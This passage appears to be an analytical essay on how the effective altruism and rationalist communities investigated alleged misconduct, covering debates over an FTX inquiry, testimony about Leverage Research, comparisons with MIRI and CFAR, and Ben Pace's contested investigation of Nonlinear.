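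Evan Gaensbauer, a longtime member of the community, announced in August 2024 that he would begin an investigation himself after reading the comments on Kagan's post. He wasn't working full-time, said he had almost no conflicts of interest, and knew people who had left the movement and might talk to him but not to insiders. Some of them might also fund the work. He offered to hold off on investigating EV's British charity until the Commission finished its inquiry, apparently unaware that it had done so in May.

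Gaensbauer might have reached witnesses whom an official inquiry would miss, but he was less able to reach the leaders. He had no authority over them, and he wrote that objections without good arguments would probably only motivate him more, which was unlikely to win their voluntary cooperation. He also argued that legal advice could no longer be a barrier for most people, since MacAskill had spoken openly in April. That is probably right for people whom nobody had any reason to sue, but it is less convincing for former Future Fund staff. It's unclear how far his project got.

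### Was there anything left to learn?

When Bensinger commented on Kagan's post, he hadn't yet heard any arguments against an inquiry, so he wrote the other side's case himself, as a dialogue with a "Hypothetical EA". This character said that well-connected people had asked around at dinner parties and learned that nobody outside FTX had done anything very bad. The character also argued that Bankman-Fried's success had been partly luck, and that any bias that had misled the movement about him would also show up in less famous cases, where people had less reason to lie. The character added that publicity would make small misjudgements seem unforgivable, and that the effective altruists closest to Bankman-Fried were among his victims.

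Bensinger replied that people who ask their friends at dinner tend to believe whatever makes their friends look good. He added that a case with very high stakes can reveal faults that stay hidden when people have little to gain by bending the truth. He most wanted to know how some effective altruists could have distrusted Bankman-Fried, with evidence to cite, while others presented him to the public as a hero.

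The next day, Michael_PJ mostly sided with the imaginary opponent, arguing that the broad picture was already clear and that probably nobody was complicit, though various people had made bad judgements or ignored useful rumours. Michael_PJ thought those people should reflect on this, and everyone else should be warier of charismatic people with few scruples and a lot of money. George Noether replied that EA might be doing considerable harm, and that having no one specific to blame was no reason to be satisfied.

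The most substantial objection came from Ben West, the former Alameda employee. He agreed that the results would be boring, because rumours are a poor way to detect fraud. If a bank relied on its executives hearing gossip about crooks and a crook got through, he argued, people would recommend proper controls rather than closer attention to gossip. He suggested that companies founded to earn money for charity might pledge to adopt some of the financial controls that American law requires of listed companies. He also cited *Why They Do It*, a book on white-collar crime, for the claim that character is a poor guide to who commits it. If so, better information about Bankman-Fried's character would not have helped much.

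David Mathers objected to the word "rumour" because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had reported specific, serious dishonesty that they had seen themselves. He also asked whether any leader had thought Bankman-Fried dodgy but worth backing for the potential gains, which he said would be a sign of a bad leader. Bensinger agreed about the word but disputed the second point, arguing that everybody has some chance of turning out to be dodgy and that a leader who dropped people over tiny doubts would be a bad leader too. Mathers clarified that he meant a significant probability, based on more than a general suspicion of rich people.

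Habryka drew the opposite conclusion from West's argument. He said that rumour was still the movement's main defence and that its leaders intended to keep relying on it because they thought it worked well enough. He therefore considered an account of how it had failed with FTX among the most useful things anyone could produce. West asked why he shouldn't put the same effort into finding a better defence. Habryka replied that a detailed case study was one of the best ways to find one. He said West might know enough from private conversations, but most people didn't, so they would struggle to argue for any particular alternative. He added that he would be happy with either project and saw little effort going into either.

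West thought that sounded reasonable but held to his main claim. Even if one kind of rumour had been accurate about FTX, he wouldn't trust it the next time. He thought two problems had held people back and that an investigation would fix neither. Few effective altruists knew anything about managing fraud, and the standard methods assume a risk manager with formal authority, which nobody in EA has.

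Jason thought they were arguing about the wrong aim. In his view, an inquiry into fraud in general would teach very little. He thought it could be useful to examine how EA had handled this kind of fraud, because the movement had been involved with crypto, where fraud was common. He also saw potential value in a broader inquiry into how the movement notices and passes on signs of any bad behaviour.

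West had the stronger argument on fraud. Jason, who wanted an inquiry, pointed out that a competent auditor with access to FTX's bank accounts would have been alarmed within days to see customers' money mixed with the firm's. Recipients of large gifts could insist on such outside checks without first holding an inquiry. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked why charities should be expected to notice what FTX's investors had missed. Habryka answered that investors could reasonably accept a substantial risk of fraud. An investor who has a 25% chance of losing everything to fraud and otherwise doubles their money still expects a 50% profit. A charity that accepts stolen money may have to return it and face lawsuits and disgrace, so it has reason to check things that investors don't.

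But audits would not have addressed the 2018 complaints about Bankman-Fried's honesty and his treatment of colleagues. The right remedy for those depends on what went wrong. If the leaders never received the complaints, the movement needs better channels for reporting misconduct. If they received them and didn't believe them, it needs someone who can check such reports. If they believed them and stayed quiet because Bankman-Fried was useful, it needs different leaders. People who say they know the broad picture have rarely said which of these happened. West acknowledged that an inquiry might have purposes other than detecting fraud. He weakly favoured having someone better known than him write up the rumours that person had heard, mainly because he thought readers would find them underwhelming.

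A survey of 39 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of senior people in the movement, gives some idea of what they had learned without an inquiry. The CEA employee who posted the results warned of their own possible bias. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 7 (very significant change), attendees gave an average of 4.0 for how much the collapse should change a typical attendee's work and 4.2 for how much it had changed their own. The two lessons they most often drew from the past year were better governance (seven mentions) and preparing for crises (six). Five people mentioned vetting leaders more carefully.

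Habryka was unimpressed by the survey, writing that even a crooked leader would report having changed after FTX, because they would have learned how not to get caught. He thought that almost none of the suggested changes had happened, and gave the lack of whistleblower systems as an example. Wise corrected him, pointing out that EV had a whistleblowing policy that covered CEA and 80,000 Hours. Habryka had not known about it, although he had recently read her guide to whistleblowing. The survey suggests that each leader drew some conclusion from FTX, but it doesn't show that they all drew the same one.

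### What research on debriefs can support

Supporters of a postmortem could also point to psychological research on whether people perform better after a debrief, or after-action review, which is a structured discussion of what they did. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. The effect size was 0.67 standard deviations, which means a typical person or team that held a debrief did better than about three-quarters of those that didn't. Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies of after-action reviews and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79 across several kinds of training outcome.

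These are large effects for a practice that takes so little time, and Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found them in teams and individuals, in simulations and real work. But the FTX case is very different from the typical study, in which a crew or surgical team carries out a task, discusses it soon afterwards and then does a similar one, so researchers can measure whether performance improved. Effective altruists may never face another Bankman-Fried, and if they do, other people will probably be making the decisions. These debriefs are also meant to help people improve, not to judge them, and people who expect to lose their jobs over the findings are unlikely to be as frank.

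Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also found that debriefs worked better when they were aligned, meaning that a debrief intended to improve a team's work focused on the team and researchers measured the team's results. This supports smaller reviews more than a single large one. The staff of 80,000 Hours could have discussed how they came to promote Bankman-Fried, and CEA's trustees how he came to join and leave their board, each in an afternoon and at almost no cost. Whether any group did so privately is mostly unknown. But the leaders who could have read the July 2022 warning in their private Slack group worked for different organisations, so a debrief at any one of them would not have included them all.

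## Testimony and inquiry at Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

Most of what outsiders know about the harm at Leverage Research comes from former members and their friends. Some wrote anonymously, several contradicted one another, and nobody outside the group could demand to see its records. Former members have been more forthcoming than the people who knew most about FTX's links with EA, few of whom have described those links in public.

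Geoff Anders, the philosopher who founded Leverage, thought the main obstacle to solving the world's worst problems was a poor understanding of human behaviour. According to Lydia Laurenson's *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), the longest history of the group, he raised his first $100,000 for this idea from Jaan Tallinn, who later lent money to Alameda, and then several hundred thousand dollars from the investor Peter Thiel.

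Members lived and worked together in Oakland and experimented on their own minds. In their main technique, "charting", a member traced an unwanted habit or feeling back to the beliefs behind it, drew the links as boxes and arrows, and tried to change the beliefs. Nevin Freeman, an early employee, charted his discomfort at walking past strangers, traced it to ideas about which people society considers creepy, and felt much calmer afterwards. From 2017 many members also practised "bodywork", in which one person touched another and tried to sense or change the other's state of mind.

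### What an outsider could see in 2018

In August 2018 an anonymous author posted a list of basic facts about Leverage on the EA Forum. Paradigm Academy, a company with largely the same staff, was about to host a conference for effective altruists, and the author wanted people to know more before attending. By the author's count, Leverage had used more than 100 person-years of work since 2011. It had spent $2.02 million between 2012 and 2016, and an associated institute had spent another $310,000. The author credited Leverage with some early EA conferences and with ideas that CFAR had used in a class, but its website had only seven blog posts. Leverage had also asked the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to exclude its site. Leverage's head of operations later said she had wanted people to read the newer content.

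The spending figures came from tax filings, so anyone could check them. Other entries rested on conversations the author didn't describe. These included claims that Leverage's leaders had exaggerated its growth and that Leverage held maps of the minds of many prospective staff and donors, made while coaching them. One commenter complained that the facts about Leverage had no logical bearing on the conference. Anders replied that he had been planning to publish some results soon. The first of four research reports appeared more than two years later.

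The best evidence in the discussion came from someone who had applied to the Pareto Fellowship, the 2016 programme that Leverage helped to run, and had made notes straight after the interview. The interviewers spent about 25 minutes teaching the applicant "belief reporting", one of Leverage's techniques, and making them practise it on the call. A second applicant remembered the same exercise and found it "supremely disconcerting". The second applicant had read the first comment before replying, so the two accounts weren't fully independent, but the first drew on notes made on the day, which are much better evidence than two-year-old memories.

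### Warnings from inside

The anonymous author had judged Leverage by what it had produced for the money, as a careful donor would. By then some members were worried about their safety.

On 4 July 2018 Emily Crotteau, whom colleagues considered unusually gifted at bodywork, called a meeting about its risks. She had listed the ill effects she had seen, including bad headaches, fever, nausea and fear. Her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis, ringing in the ears and rashes. Members had also begun to describe as "emergencies" episodes in which someone screamed or convulsed and needed help for hours or days. Crotteau recommended slowing the research down.

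Laurenson gives two accounts of what followed. Crotteau remembers Anders telling her she had done something bad by making people less willing to experiment. Anders says he believed that she and her friends were trying to "monopolize" bodywork. Both accounts could be true, and in both he treated a safety warning mainly as a problem with the person who gave it. He also had a reason to want bodywork to continue, because it impressed funders quickly and in 2017 he had promised Thiel that within three years he would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline.

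Crotteau's meeting was a small retrospective review held while there was still time to act on it. It had witnesses, a written list and a recommendation, but the person who could have adopted the recommendation didn't want it. Freeman tried a scientific check, also without success. Some colleagues believed they could sense information about a person from several feet away, so he asked them to say whether anyone was standing on the other side of a wall. Instead they told him about past successes, and he could always think of another way they might have known.

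Leverage formally investigated at least one complaint, in which a woman accused a senior member of sexual abuse and misconduct. Anders, Leverage's founder, told Laurenson that an internal investigation had concluded that the man "acted with bad judgment". The man denies any wrongdoing and calls the matter a messy conflict with a former girlfriend who was not a colleague. The woman declined to comment, so outsiders know the findings only from Anders's one-line summary.

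By late 2018 some members thought people could pass harmful mental contents to one another. They called these "intention objects", and a few called them demons. During a few months that members remember as the "Intention War", rival subgroups feared infection or attack. Tee Barnett, who had joined that year, told Laurenson that colleagues had accused him of unknowingly spreading the objects and had asked him to stay away from a good friend. He refused and left the subgroup. In 2019 Anders shut down or reorganised most of Leverage, and nearly everyone left.

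### The agreement on sharing information

Leverage restricted what members could publish while they worked there. When the group broke up, it circulated an agreement on sharing information, and readers of the first detailed accounts understood that Anders had got everyone to promise not to speak badly of the group. One reader thought a ban on criticism alone would be much worse than a ban on all comment, because the public would hear only from people with something nice to say.

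In October 2021 a board member of Paradigm wrote in an email that the document had never been legally binding, that just over half of those concerned had signed it, and that former members should feel free to describe their experiences and to criticise Anders or the organisations. So "everyone" was probably an exaggeration. But the email came about two years after the break-up, by which time people who felt bound by their signatures had already kept quiet. People can also feel bound by a promise that isn't legally enforceable, especially when most of their friends have made it too.

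### Two accounts in 2021

In September 2021 Anders was raising money for a smaller Leverage with a new research focus. An anonymous friend of several former members thought funders should know about the original organization, and posted *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong. The post described how the group had worked but did not judge whether it had done more good or harm, because some former members felt severely harmed and others thought the experiment deeply worthwhile.

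According to the author, about half the members lived in a building that Leverage ran. Staff had regular sessions with a "trainer", who both judged their work and acted as something like a therapist. Many considered Anders one of the best theorists in the world and believed that no other organisation had a plan that could save the world. The stated aim was to discover theories of human behaviour, build up power and eventually take over American or global government. The author suggested comparing the group with a published checklist of the features of a "high-demand group", a term they thought more precise than "cult".

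The author had been friends with a few members between 2016 and 2018, and said that no claim depended on a single contact. This gives some protection against a malicious or mistaken source, but friends in a small circle repeat one another's stories, so three people who heard something from the same colleague can look like three independent witnesses. A LessWrong moderator vouched for the author as a trustworthy member of the community without endorsing the post. The choice of subject added more credibility than either assurance, because many people can confirm or deny who lived in a building or who supervised whom. Laurenson later confirmed much of the list, including the shared housing, the rules on information and Anders's relationships with employees.

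The author included Anders's relationships with subordinates in the post as questionable management, and said they had no reason to think any were non-consensual. They then almost regretted mentioning the relationships because the subject was distorting readers' overall picture.

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published an account of more than 8,000 words about her time at Leverage on Medium in October, under her own name. She wrote that she had lived for months in almost constant terror of other people invading her mind, and had prayed for hours most nights to be rid of demons she felt she had picked up from colleagues. She recognised in herself many of the listed after-effects of leaving a cult, as well as symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. She acknowledged that all this would sound insane.

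Only Curzi could have supplied most of that, and she is best placed to say what she felt. Her account is weaker evidence of what other people did and meant. For example, she wrote that a superior had told her that her funding was in question, and that this person and Anders doubted her commitment. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that readers couldn't tell from this whether Anders was behind the warning or the superior was using his name. The difference matters for deciding who was responsible, and only Anders, the superior or someone who heard them talk could settle it.

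### Former members who disagreed

Some former members described Leverage more favourably. One wrote anonymously that their colleagues had been kind and thoughtful, that Leverage had respected their wishes and boundaries, and that the intellectual environment was the best of their life. They said the worst part was the hostility of effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. They also knew of at least two former employees whose experiences had been seriously bad.

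Leverage's former head of operations, writing as Cathleen, published a very long history of the group in December 2021. She believed it had made groundbreaking discoveries about the mind, and rejected the idea that its leaders had spent years trying to brainwash people. But she also described exhausting herself for the project until colleagues she had supported turned against her for reasons she never learned. After the project ended, only one of them contacted her to ask how she was. One reader who admired her efforts concluded the project had been so psychologically unhealthy that it was bound to fall apart. Others thanked her for the insight into life there but still doubted the discoveries.

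A participant in the Pareto Fellowship recognised milder forms of much of what Curzi described, such as grand claims about the group's psychological techniques and fear that staff would use what people revealed in sessions to manipulate them. The participant also found many of the techniques useful and saw nothing involving demons.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Leverage employed at least 60 people over eight years, in subgroups that came to believe different things, and Curzi was there for the last and worst part. Someone who left in 2016 could truthfully describe a friendly research group with eccentric ideas. The anonymous defender, Cathleen and Curzi all chose to write, so we can't infer from their accounts what proportion of members had each kind of experience. To find out, someone would have to contact everyone who had worked there, including those who wanted to forget it.

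### Who comes forward

Fear of reprisal affected who testified, and in what form. The 2018 list was anonymous because its writer wanted to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved in Leverage. After he commented openly in 2021, he learned by email that Anders had once guessed he had written it. He then confirmed this, partly so that readers would know he had not also written the 2021 post or two other anonymous contributions.

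A group of effective altruists sent Curzi $15,000 and set aside another $85,000 for people who published similar accounts. They said the money was meant only to offset the burden of speaking up, not to compensate for harm at Leverage. They didn't publish fixed criteria because they worried that people would write whatever qualified. They were right to worry, because paying for accounts "like hers" encourages negative accounts more than positive ones, even if nobody invents anything. However, former members who wanted to say something favourable also feared for their reputations.

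In the comments on Curzi's account, one person asked for more direct evidence of what Anders himself had done, and wondered whether his immediate circle had abused their power without him. This was a reasonable question that any formal inquiry would have asked, but a reader said that seeing it had made them more reluctant to tell their own story, and the commenter added a note regretting this. Another participant observed that apart from Curzi, who had not returned to the discussion, almost none of the people Leverage had affected most deeply had written anything there. A private interviewer can press a witness on a weak point and still keep their trust, but on a public forum hundreds of strangers see the questioning, including people who may be deciding whether to come forward themselves.

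The same forum was poor at sharing out responsibility. One contributor warned that former members might be tempted to blame Anders for everything, and told them they were "not helpless peons". The contributor argued that a leader's misconduct usually depends on others who hide information, flatter him or protect the housing and status they get from him. This describes a collective failure well, but few people volunteer an account of how they themselves enabled a leader.

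### How checking stalled

Leverage's research was hard to review even when its critics had the documents. Outsiders published detailed criticisms of Anders's psychological theory in 2012 and 2014, and a Leverage employee replied that the second was about an obsolete paper. By then the group was developing its ideas too quickly, and publishing too little, for outsiders to assess the current version.

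In December 2021 an effective altruist who had spent an evening at Leverage's house in 2014 tried again to understand the group. He read the original theory paper, Anders's four research reports and Cathleen's history, and drafted an explanation of why members believed in breakthroughs he couldn't find. He suggested that Leverage had stopped seeking outside criticism early on, after a disappointing response, and that members who lived and worked together then lost the ability to tell whether their discoveries were new or useful.

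He sent Leverage the draft before publishing it, which he considered good practice. Staff pointed out errors, omissions and bad phrasing, and he corrected them. They exchanged more than 10,000 words of email in three weeks, until he ran out of time and motivation and put the draft away. He found it again the following year and published it in October 2022, largely as it stood, with a note explaining what had happened. Leverage still disagreed with his conclusion.

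His correspondents at Leverage don't seem to have done anything wrong, and their corrections improved the text. But they were defending their life's work and he was writing a blog post in his spare time, so he was likely to give up first. A reviewer can reduce this imbalance by asking the subject for factual corrections by a fixed date and publishing any remaining disagreement alongside the text.

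Because of the delay, his draft was also out of date when he published it. In April 2022 Leverage had released a report of its own inquiry into members' experiences, along with a paper on its intention research, and the draft took account of neither. Anders had founded Leverage and still led it, so readers of the inquiry report had at least as much reason for caution as readers of Effective Ventures' summaries of its lawyers' work. A reviewer with time to compare that report with the accounts by Curzi, Cathleen and the anonymous former employee would have been very useful then.

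The reviewer and Anders could not settle their dispute by email, but they agreed on a bet. If by October 2032 any Leverage paper based mainly on the pre-2019 research has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there, the reviewer will give $100 to a charity of Anders's choice. Otherwise Anders will pay. The bet is a sensible way to handle the dispute, though it tests only whether the research was influential, not how members were treated.

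### The comparison with MIRI and CFAR

That October, Curzi's account prompted Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, to write about her own experiences in and around MIRI and CFAR. She argued that much of what Curzi described at Leverage had parallels there, and people immediately disagreed about whether the comparison was fair.

Commenters under Curzi's account also compared Leverage with other organisations. One, who had written the 2018 list, scored several organisations he knew by how far they could distort a person's sense of reality. He gave Leverage about 9 and said that none of the others, which included MIRI, CFAR and CEA, would score above 7. Another commenter, who had been close to these organisations, said that some had a few related problems but that Leverage seemed much more extreme. Brennan later judged that CFAR was never nearly as bad as Leverage.

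This seems right but incomplete. A 7 is not very reassuring on a scale where Leverage is a 9, and the numbers were one man's impressions. Taylor could also be right about the parallels even if her critics are right about the degree. For instance, Brennan found that CFAR blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy, which resembles how Leverage's trainers acted as both managers and therapists. A practice can do some harm even in a much healthier organisation, and people there may be slower to notice it if a notorious group nearby is doing something worse.

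Anna Salamon of CFAR wrote in the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* that CFAR had recently held an event called "Speaking for the Dead", after a novel by Orson Scott Card. Current and former staff tried to name as much as they could of what had happened at CFAR, particularly anything people had hidden, consciously or not. Salamon had found the event healing and hoped that former members of Leverage could do something similar.

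A former CFAR employee then wrote that he had turned down his invitation. He had worked there for three years, two of them as curriculum director and head of workshops. He could not make himself believe that he was welcome or that it would be safe for him to go. He believed Salamon's account of how the event had felt to those present, and stressed that his absence was a fact about him. He still wanted readers to know about it, and added that he wasn't the only former staff member who had stayed away.

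An event like this attracts different people than a forum does. People still on good terms with an organisation are more likely to accept its invitation to talk about the past, and they can be frank with one another because the most aggrieved are absent. Such a meeting may well help those who attend, but its findings would be more reliable if the absentees had spoken separately with an interviewer they trusted.

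### Laurenson's history

Laurenson published her history on 1 July 2026, after two and a half years of work. Unlike earlier writers, she was friends with many former members, and Anders and others had encouraged her to write about the group. Anders gave her sixteen recorded interviews, and several other members spoke under their own names.

Laurenson was also open about her methods in *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*. She writes that she had a contract with *New York* magazine and wrote about a dozen drafts for it, but withdrew because she didn't think she could publish a version there that was free of subtle hostility towards Leverage and towards a spiritual outlook she shared with its members. She hired professional fact-checkers herself and let nobody in the story read it or approve quotations before publication.

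She is also open about her conflicts of interest. The history begins with the recruitment of James Dama, a close friend of hers. She refused offers of significant sums from former members, but was paid a small amount to help with a coaching programme run by Crotteau and Barnett, both named sources. She also accepted $35,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Tallinn, Leverage's first big funder. She expected to spend at most $15,000 of it on fact-checking and other costs.

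In *Crying Through the Walls*, Morris, who wrote a book about Bankman-Fried, called the history "paid propaganda" because of the grant. Laurenson replied that Tallinn doesn't run the programme that paid her, that she had been told he was not involved, and that as far as she knew she had never dealt with him. The timing supports her, since she applied for the money after she had a nearly publishable draft. But she admitted that offending certain people could cost her future funding, which is a fair reason to read her carefully.

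Her friendships probably influenced the text more than the money did. *Over Leveraged*, an article in the newsletter Today in Tabs, described her as "clearly both a friend and a fan" of Anders. She responds to such criticism by saying that people at Leverage would never have trusted a more distant writer. She is probably right, but friendly sources can influence a writer's choice of subject without saying anything false.

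Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, a former Leverage intern, made this objection most precisely. He thought almost everything in the history was literally true and recommended it to anyone looking for facts, but he called it "mediocre" because he thought it had the wrong emphasis and left out what was central. He alleged that Leverage had placed spies in other organisations, had tried to take over CEA and had told many outright lies in the process. He also thought the history made it sound as if the group had fallen apart because it encountered ancient magic, through no fault of its members. He gave no evidence for the allegations in those remarks, though he had also worked at CEA and may have seen some of this himself.

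The history is unflattering, whatever its author's sympathies. Anders told Laurenson that the worst thing he had done was to have a secret affair with a colleague in 2018 while already involved with another employee, and that he had reasoned much less well in that period. People rarely invent admissions of that kind, so they are among the strongest evidence in the record. Morris, though hostile, thought the history confirmed Curzi's central claim that the experiments had traumatised participants. He noted Laurenson's report that Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive. Morris was less accurate in presenting bodywork as a new discovery, since the anonymous LessWrong author had described it in 2021.

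The history also let readers compare Curzi's account, point by point, with the memories of people who had been there.

| Matter | Curzi in 2021 | Later testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Demons | She felt that she had caught them from colleagues | Barnett, who spent time in her working group, remembers the word; members of other groups were slower to use it |
| Crystals | A sign of how far out of control things had got | Dama says a visitor brought them and they seemed to make a difference |
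| Séances | Members held them | Some colleagues admit using the word but say she misrepresented the activity |
| A psychotic break | She believed that at least one person had one | The person she most likely meant denies it; Habryka says that several people clearly had one |

Most of the disagreements are about how to interpret what happened. Curzi and Dama, for example, agree that there were crystals. One former member of Curzi's working group, however, told Laurenson that many of her specific claims were "diametrically opposed" to what had happened. The former member respected Curzi's experience and accepted that they themselves couldn't have known everything.

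Several of these people were recalling 2018 in interviews held in 2024, after years of talking to one another and reading one another's accounts. Surviving records are a better guide. They include the outline Crotteau wrote for the July meeting, Leverage's handbook, which warned recruits of side effects such as severe depression and paranoia, and a recording of a November 2018 talk in which Anders discussed "magic".

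The claim about a psychotic break is harder to resolve. Laurenson found the person she thought Curzi had in mind, who said they had communicated strangely because that was normal in the psychology programme. Their boss remembered them working as usual. Laurenson also noted that nobody claimed a professional had diagnosed a psychotic break at Leverage, and concluded that there was little evidence of one. Curzi declined to comment, so Laurenson couldn't confirm that she had the right person.

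This was a proper attempt at cross-checking, but a boss's account and the lack of a diagnosis can't rule much out. In the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, one participant wrote that people often fail to notice a friend's psychosis even in ordinary settings. An acquaintance of theirs had said that God was talking to him through his cereal box, and a friend who heard this took it for a metaphor. Psychosis would have been even easier to miss at Leverage, where colleagues discussed demons at work and someone reportedly believed he was learning directly from Immanuel Kant.

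## Community members who investigate named people and organisations

Former members of Leverage mostly told their own stories. In 2023 two former employees of Nonlinear, another small group, were too frightened to do that, so Ben Pace, a Lightcone Infrastructure employee they had never met, spent six months collecting their accounts and checking them with other people. He had no power to make anyone talk or hand over documents. His investigation is unusually easy to follow because he, the people he accused and a critic of his methods all wrote about it at length.

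### From a reference check to an investigation

Nonlinear helps start projects meant to reduce existential risks, particularly from AI. Emerson Spartz, an internet entrepreneur who paid for most of it, founded it in 2021 with Kat Woods, a longtime effective altruist. They travelled the world with Spartz's brother Drew, and two employees lived and travelled with them for part of 2022.

In early 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz applied to visit Lightcone's offices in Berkeley, where Pace handled applications. According to *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023), Woods's references were positive, but someone else told Pace of former employees who felt taken advantage of over pay and were afraid to come forward. Pace allowed the visit anyway, because he thought people could easily abuse a system that banned visitors over vague anonymous reports. He told Woods the report weighed on his mind.

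On 7 March, during the visit, a second person warned Pace, who drafted a paragraph for an office Slack channel saying that he took the reports seriously but couldn't vouch for them. The person asked him not to post it, for fear that Nonlinear would punish the former employees. In April he drafted another short warning, and someone in touch with the two former employees advised him to hold off until he had reached a verdict. The former employees expected that readers wouldn't take a weak post seriously, and that Nonlinear might then privately criticise them to their new employers. Pace decided he had to know enough to vouch for their accounts himself. In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* (Pace, 2023), he admits that he probably wouldn't have started if he had known how much work this would take.

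Pace spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders, and read texts and bank records that the two former employees gave him. He first estimated that he had spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation, and later about 320. Oliver Habryka said that Lightcone's staff had spent close to a thousand hours in total. Pace finished a first draft on 15 June, got written consent from both former employees on 30 August and published on 7 September, calling them Alice and Chloe.

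Pace also paid each of them $5,000 of his own money after publication, much as a group of effective altruists had paid Zoe Curzi after her account of Leverage. He disclosed this in the post and said it was for their courage and the dozens of hours they had given him. But his chat logs show that he was already planning to discuss a payment with them in early April, before he had done most of the checking. A source who expects money after publication has a small additional reason to want the story published. The sum was modest for the work, though, and neither of them seems to have been eager for publicity.

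The bias in Pace's process is a bigger concern. One reader of the closing notes thought that aiming for a post people would take seriously was a bit like writing the conclusion first. Pace agreed that the process was biased towards a case against Nonlinear, but thought the threat of retaliation justified this. He said that if the threat turned out to be essentially groundless, he had made a fairly serious mistake. He guessed that if he had found the accusations false, he would have posted a short note saying so.

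### The dispute over a week's delay

*Effective Aspersions* (TracingWoodgrains, 2023), the main critique of the investigation, gives the fullest account of the last few days. Its pseudonymous author, a law student who also works for a podcast, had not heard of Nonlinear until that December.

Woods had known since March that Pace had concerns, but Pace sent the founders his list of accusations less than a week before publication. About 60 hours before publication, they spoke to him for three hours and told him that Alice was a liar and that some of his accusations were exaggerated or invented. He wrote up their side for the post, and Emerson Spartz called it a "Good summary!" The founders also asked for a week to put together their evidence. Pace and Habryka refused because they had promised their sources a publication date, and Habryka thought another 40 hours of work was too much to ask.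 The founders then threatened to sue Lightcone for defamation unless it delayed publication.

The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg obtained a draft and warned that it contained falsehoods. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

Many commenters considered the lawsuit threat unacceptable, and one wrote that it had reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98%. TracingWoodgrains thought this reaction was unfair to people who honestly believed they could prove that someone was about to libel them. TracingWoodgrains also pointed out that, under American law, writers can be liable for repeating a false accusation even if they attribute it to someone else and say they doubt it. Pace's careful hedging therefore gave him less legal protection than his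 defenders assumed.

Habryka challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask investigative reporters whether the critique's standards were realistic. They wrote a neutral description of the case together, and TracingWoodgrains sent it to several journalists, three of whom replied. Katie Herzog said she would have delayed publication. Jesse Singal said it depended on whether the group could produce evidence, which it should be able to do fairly quickly. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* thought the request for more time was a judgement call, but said she would be very wary of promising sources a date. Herzog and Singal employ TracingWoodgrains, so Lewis's answer is the most independent of the three. It also best identifies the mistake, because once Pace had promised a date, he had to weigh every correction against the deadline.

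Nonlinear could not have written a complete rebuttal in a week, since it took three months to publish one. But Woods posted screenshots about one disputed claim in the comments soon after publication, so a week would probably have been enough to fix the worst errors. Pace's sources had lived with their fears for more than a year and he had been investigating for six months, so waiting another week seems clearly better, unless he had a specific reason to think the founders would use it to harm them.

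### Which claims held up

Woods published *Nonlinear's Evidence* (Woods, 2023) on 12 December, with an appendix of about 200 pages. The founders had earlier said that they disputed at least 85 of Pace's claims.

| Matter | Pace's post | Nonlinear's reply | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe's pay | $1,000 a month plus living costs, after a verbal agreement on about $75,000 a year in total | A written contract set out this arrangement, worth about $70,000 | Both sides agree on the cash; Pace left out the contract |
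| Silencing | The founders frightened both employees into silence | Woods warned Alice that telling the truth about her would end her career, because Alice was spreading lies | Woods confirms the warning to Alice but disputes that it was wrong |
| Food | Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice when she was ill | They bought some, had some in the house and offered to cook it | The messages contradict Pace's wording; Alice denies getting the food they say they bought |
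| Drugs | Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | She asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy | TracingWoodgrains found Pace's wording misleading; Habryka suspected there was more to it |
| Living apart | Employees couldn't live apart from the founders | Alice did so for two of her four months | Nonlinear says dozens of people can confirm it |
| Project money | Alice expected control of $100,000 for her project | She managed about $240,000, which always belonged to Nonlinear | Screenshots support Nonlinear on who owned it; what Alice believed is unclear |

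Pace got several vivid details wrong or described them misleadingly, and those details alarmed readers most. The general picture held up better. Nobody disputes that two employees lived with their bosses, travelled with them and received most of their pay as rent, food and flights. A commenter who had spent time with both sides confirmed that the founders didn't reliably keep agreements about money and roles. The commenter had resolved their own problems with Nonlinear easily, but thought someone in a less secure position could have been hurt.

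Pace considered the silencing the worst thing he had found, and Nonlinear's reply partly supports him on this. Woods wrote that warning a slanderer before correcting the record is often kinder than just correcting it. That is reasonable if Alice was lying, but if she was mostly telling the truth, a well-connected former boss threatened to end her career for doing so.

Nonlinear's documents about pay were a good answer to Pace. But Nonlinear also argued that the accusers were unhappy because of their own troubled histories, and published private information about them to support this. Much of this was the founders' recollection, which readers could check no better than Alice's. Publishing it also showed future witnesses what might happen to them if they came forward, which made it a poor response to a charge of retaliation.

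Most of the remaining disputes are about conversations among five people, many of which were not recorded. After the reply appeared, Pace wrote in *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies* that he was rechecking the two or three claims it most contradicted and intended to publish the results. Almost a year and a half after writing the critique, TracingWoodgrains noted that no reply had come. Nonlinear rejects most of the post and Habryka defended much of it, but readers still do not know which of his own claims Pace would now withdraw.

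### The callout post of April 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong member called plex published *Evil is bad, actually* (plex, 2026), accusing two people long known in the rationalist scene of manipulating others in ways that led to serious mental health crises. It is a callout post, a public accusation meant to warn others, and plex did not present it as the result of an investigation.

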